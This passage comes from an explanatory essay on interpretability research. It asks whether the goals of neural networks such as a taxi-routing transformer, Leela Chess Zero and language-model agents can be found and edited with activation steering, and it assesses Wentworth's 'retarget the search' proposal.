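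Another direction in TaxiGPT comes close to the third kind of goal, a property over time. Random walks often pass the destination before they stop. Beckmann and colleagues computed the difference vector between rides that ended at the destination and rides that passed through it early and kept going. Subtracting this vector at every move cut the average length of successful routes from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest path, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. Adding it lengthened the routes and lowered that share to 41.7%.

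This changes how the network pursues a destination without involving a position. The vector exists because the training rides varied in this respect, which made it useful for the network to represent the difference and gave the researchers examples to compare. The rides contained nothing like a rule against using Broadway, so there is no reason to expect a vector for one.

### A chess network with one token per square

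Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, uses a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. Its activations are therefore indexed by square, as in a convolutional channel, although the network has no convolutions. The engine's goal is an arrangement of pieces rather than a particular square, since checkmate can happen almost anywhere on the board.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They ran it without its usual search program on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle had one winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. To see which squares mattered, the team replaced the activations at one square in one layer at a time with those from a board with one small change, such as an added or missing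 piece.

Replacing the layer 10 activations of the square where the player's *next* piece would land, two moves later, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, among the 61 that remain after excluding that square, the square where the first piece lands and the changed square. The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the later square back to the square of the first move. Setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero, in that head, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

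Leela therefore represents its plans on the squares they concern, much like the path channels in Sokoban. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later extended this finding, reporting signs that the network considers moves up to the seventh, with effects that differ a good deal between sets of puzzles. The edits in these studies replaced activations to see what stopped working. They didn't give Leela a new plan, and no square represents the goal of winning.

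Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found something closer to an editable preference in the same network. They read off the move that each layer would choose if the network stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and in 97.0% of cases its forecast of the result favoured the winning move over the one it played. They traced the mistake to late layers that favour safe play. Steering against that preference recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles.

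Caution doesn't correspond to a square, so this is limited evidence that researchers can edit a goal that isn't a place. The team chose puzzles in which some layer had already found the answer, so the edit only had to remove an obstacle. The goal was still to win, and the edit changed how much risk the network would take to do so.

### Steering language models

Language models have no board, but the most common method for editing them grew out of the maze work. In January 2023, having seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner put the chance that such vectors could quickly remove or change a language model's values at 60%. Later that year, he and several others published a version for language models called *activation addition*, which uses the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts instead of two mazes. In GPT-2 XL, adding the difference between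 "Love" and "Hate" made continuations of "I hate you because" affectionate.

This vector changed the tone of the text. Other edits change the topic. For example, Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Neither kind of edit gives the model a goal.

Even for topics, plain instructions can work better than editing activations. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma models write about a given concept. Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning, which retrains the model's weights. A vector can still be useful to someone who can't rely on the model to follow instructions.

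The reliability of the vectors also varies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests a common variant that averages the difference over many pairs of examples. It measures the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, one of which shows the desired behaviour. Each vector was built from 250 training examples and tested on 500 questions. On average, steering raised the score of the desired answer for all seven types of prompt used to build the vectors. But on the six datasets where steering worked worst, it moved the scores in the wrong direction for about half of the questions.

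An average can hide such a failure. If steering raises the score difference by 2 on half of the questions and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the mean effect is zero. Someone editing an agent's goal needs to know what the edit does in the particular case.

These tests also measure which answer a model chooses, but a pursued goal should show up over many steps. A model could choose the cautious answer to a question and still act recklessly in a long task, so a better test would let it act.

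*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model reads a grid as text, reasons in words, and then picks one step at a time towards a goal square. A small neural network could recover the goal's approximate position from the model's activations at a few tokens. Even on 15×15 grids, the network's best guess was less than two squares off on average.

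A linear probe did much worse, with 39.1% accuracy on 11×11 grids against 75.7% for the small network. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, which would count against methods that add a single direction. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the probe's scores were fixed weighted sums of the activations and a square's coordinates. A change in the activations therefore shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount on every square, so the probe could hardly recover a map, however the model stores it. Separate probes for each square, like those for the maze transformers, would be a fairer test.

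The team then tried to change the goal. It made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and in the best step, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying any one of the three layers tested never changed the model's step in 456 attempts, whether the copied tokens came from the grid or from the points where the probes had found the goal. Copying all layers together did change the step, but only at the grid's own tokens or at the token just before the answer.

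Neither successful edit shows that the model stores its goal in a particular place. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens amounts to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer probably transfers a decision the model has already made. The failures are more informative because they show that finding a goal with a probe doesn't mean it can be edited there. They are preliminary, though, and a combination of a few layers might have worked.

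The same model was drawn to keys without being asked to collect them. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. This attraction is an object-goal of the kind in the table. It is a better test of editing than a target square, because a new prompt can move the target square but didn't create the attraction to keys. Arghal and colleagues did not try to edit it.

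The clearest edits to how a network pursues a goal, such as those to wandering in TaxiGPT and caution in Leela, were made in networks trained on a single activity. There is much less evidence that a vector has changed a language model's goal over many steps.

### Retargeting the search

Some researchers hope that more capable systems will be easier to edit in this respect. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed to "retarget the search" by finding the network's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, finding the general-purpose search process it uses to make plans, and then setting the target of that process to the concept.

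The plan assumes that the network contains a usable concept of the desired goal and that its search takes the goal as an input that someone can replace. If the goal is instead built into the steps of the search, there is no separate input to replace.

Wentworth's argument for the second assumption is that a capable planner breaks a large problem into smaller ones, and learning a separate method for each would be wasteful. Planning a trip, for example, means working out how to get a ticket, how to pack and how to reach the station. Training should therefore favour one method that accepts many targets.

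A language model can also receive a new goal in every prompt while its weights stay the same, so the current goal has to reach its decisions through its activations. TaxiGPT offers some evidence that a model can separate its goal from its means of reaching it, because removing the compass took away the destination but left the taxi's ability to follow streets almost unchanged. If larger systems separate the two in the same way, an editor could change one without breaking the other.

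The studies of trained networks mostly count against the proposal. Some networks don't seem to search at all. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers that learn to find rewards from experience recorded in their input, without changes to their weights. If such a network plans a route, its next step should depend on the remembered squares along that route. Blocking the network's access to those squares, along with other tests for planning, gave no evidence that it relies on a path to the goal.

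Other networks, such as the Sokoban network, search for a goal that is built into their weights and cannot be swapped. In Leela, look-ahead finds the winning move, but later layers override it in favor of safer play. An editor who redirected the look-ahead perfectly would still have to deal with that preference.

TaxiGPT shows a subtler problem, which is that a search can accept many targets but only of one kind. The model does have something like a slot for the goal, but the slot is a plane with two axes, which can hold only a bearing and a strength. Even if the network had a perfect concept of Broadway, an edit to that plane could not express "avoid Broadway".

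The appeal to instructions also has a gap, because a model that receives its goal in a prompt may never copy it to one place. It can attend to the prompt at each step and in many layers, which would explain why Arghal and colleagues could change the model's step only by replacing the prompt's activations in all layers at once. Such a replacement is retargeting in a sense, but it achieves nothing that a new prompt wouldn't.

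For the networks that researchers have examined so far, the case against retargeting the search is stronger than the case for it. But almost all of these networks learned a single task, and Wentworth's argument concerns systems that must handle many. The maze team doubts that retargeting would be practical even in those systems.

An experiment could test whether an agent has a general slot for goals or can only choose from a fixed set. A Sokoban agent would receive an instruction at the start of each level, such as "boxes on targets" or "boxes in corners". In some levels, the boxes would start in a straight line, and the line would indicate which colour of target counts. The agent would have to recognise lines of boxes but would never have a reason to build one. The researcher would then find the activations that respond to a line and write them into the place that holds the instruction.

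If the agent starts to line up boxes, its search can work toward a concept that was never its goal before, as Wentworth's proposal requires. If the edit works only with instructions from training, the researcher can choose among learned goals but can't add new ones.
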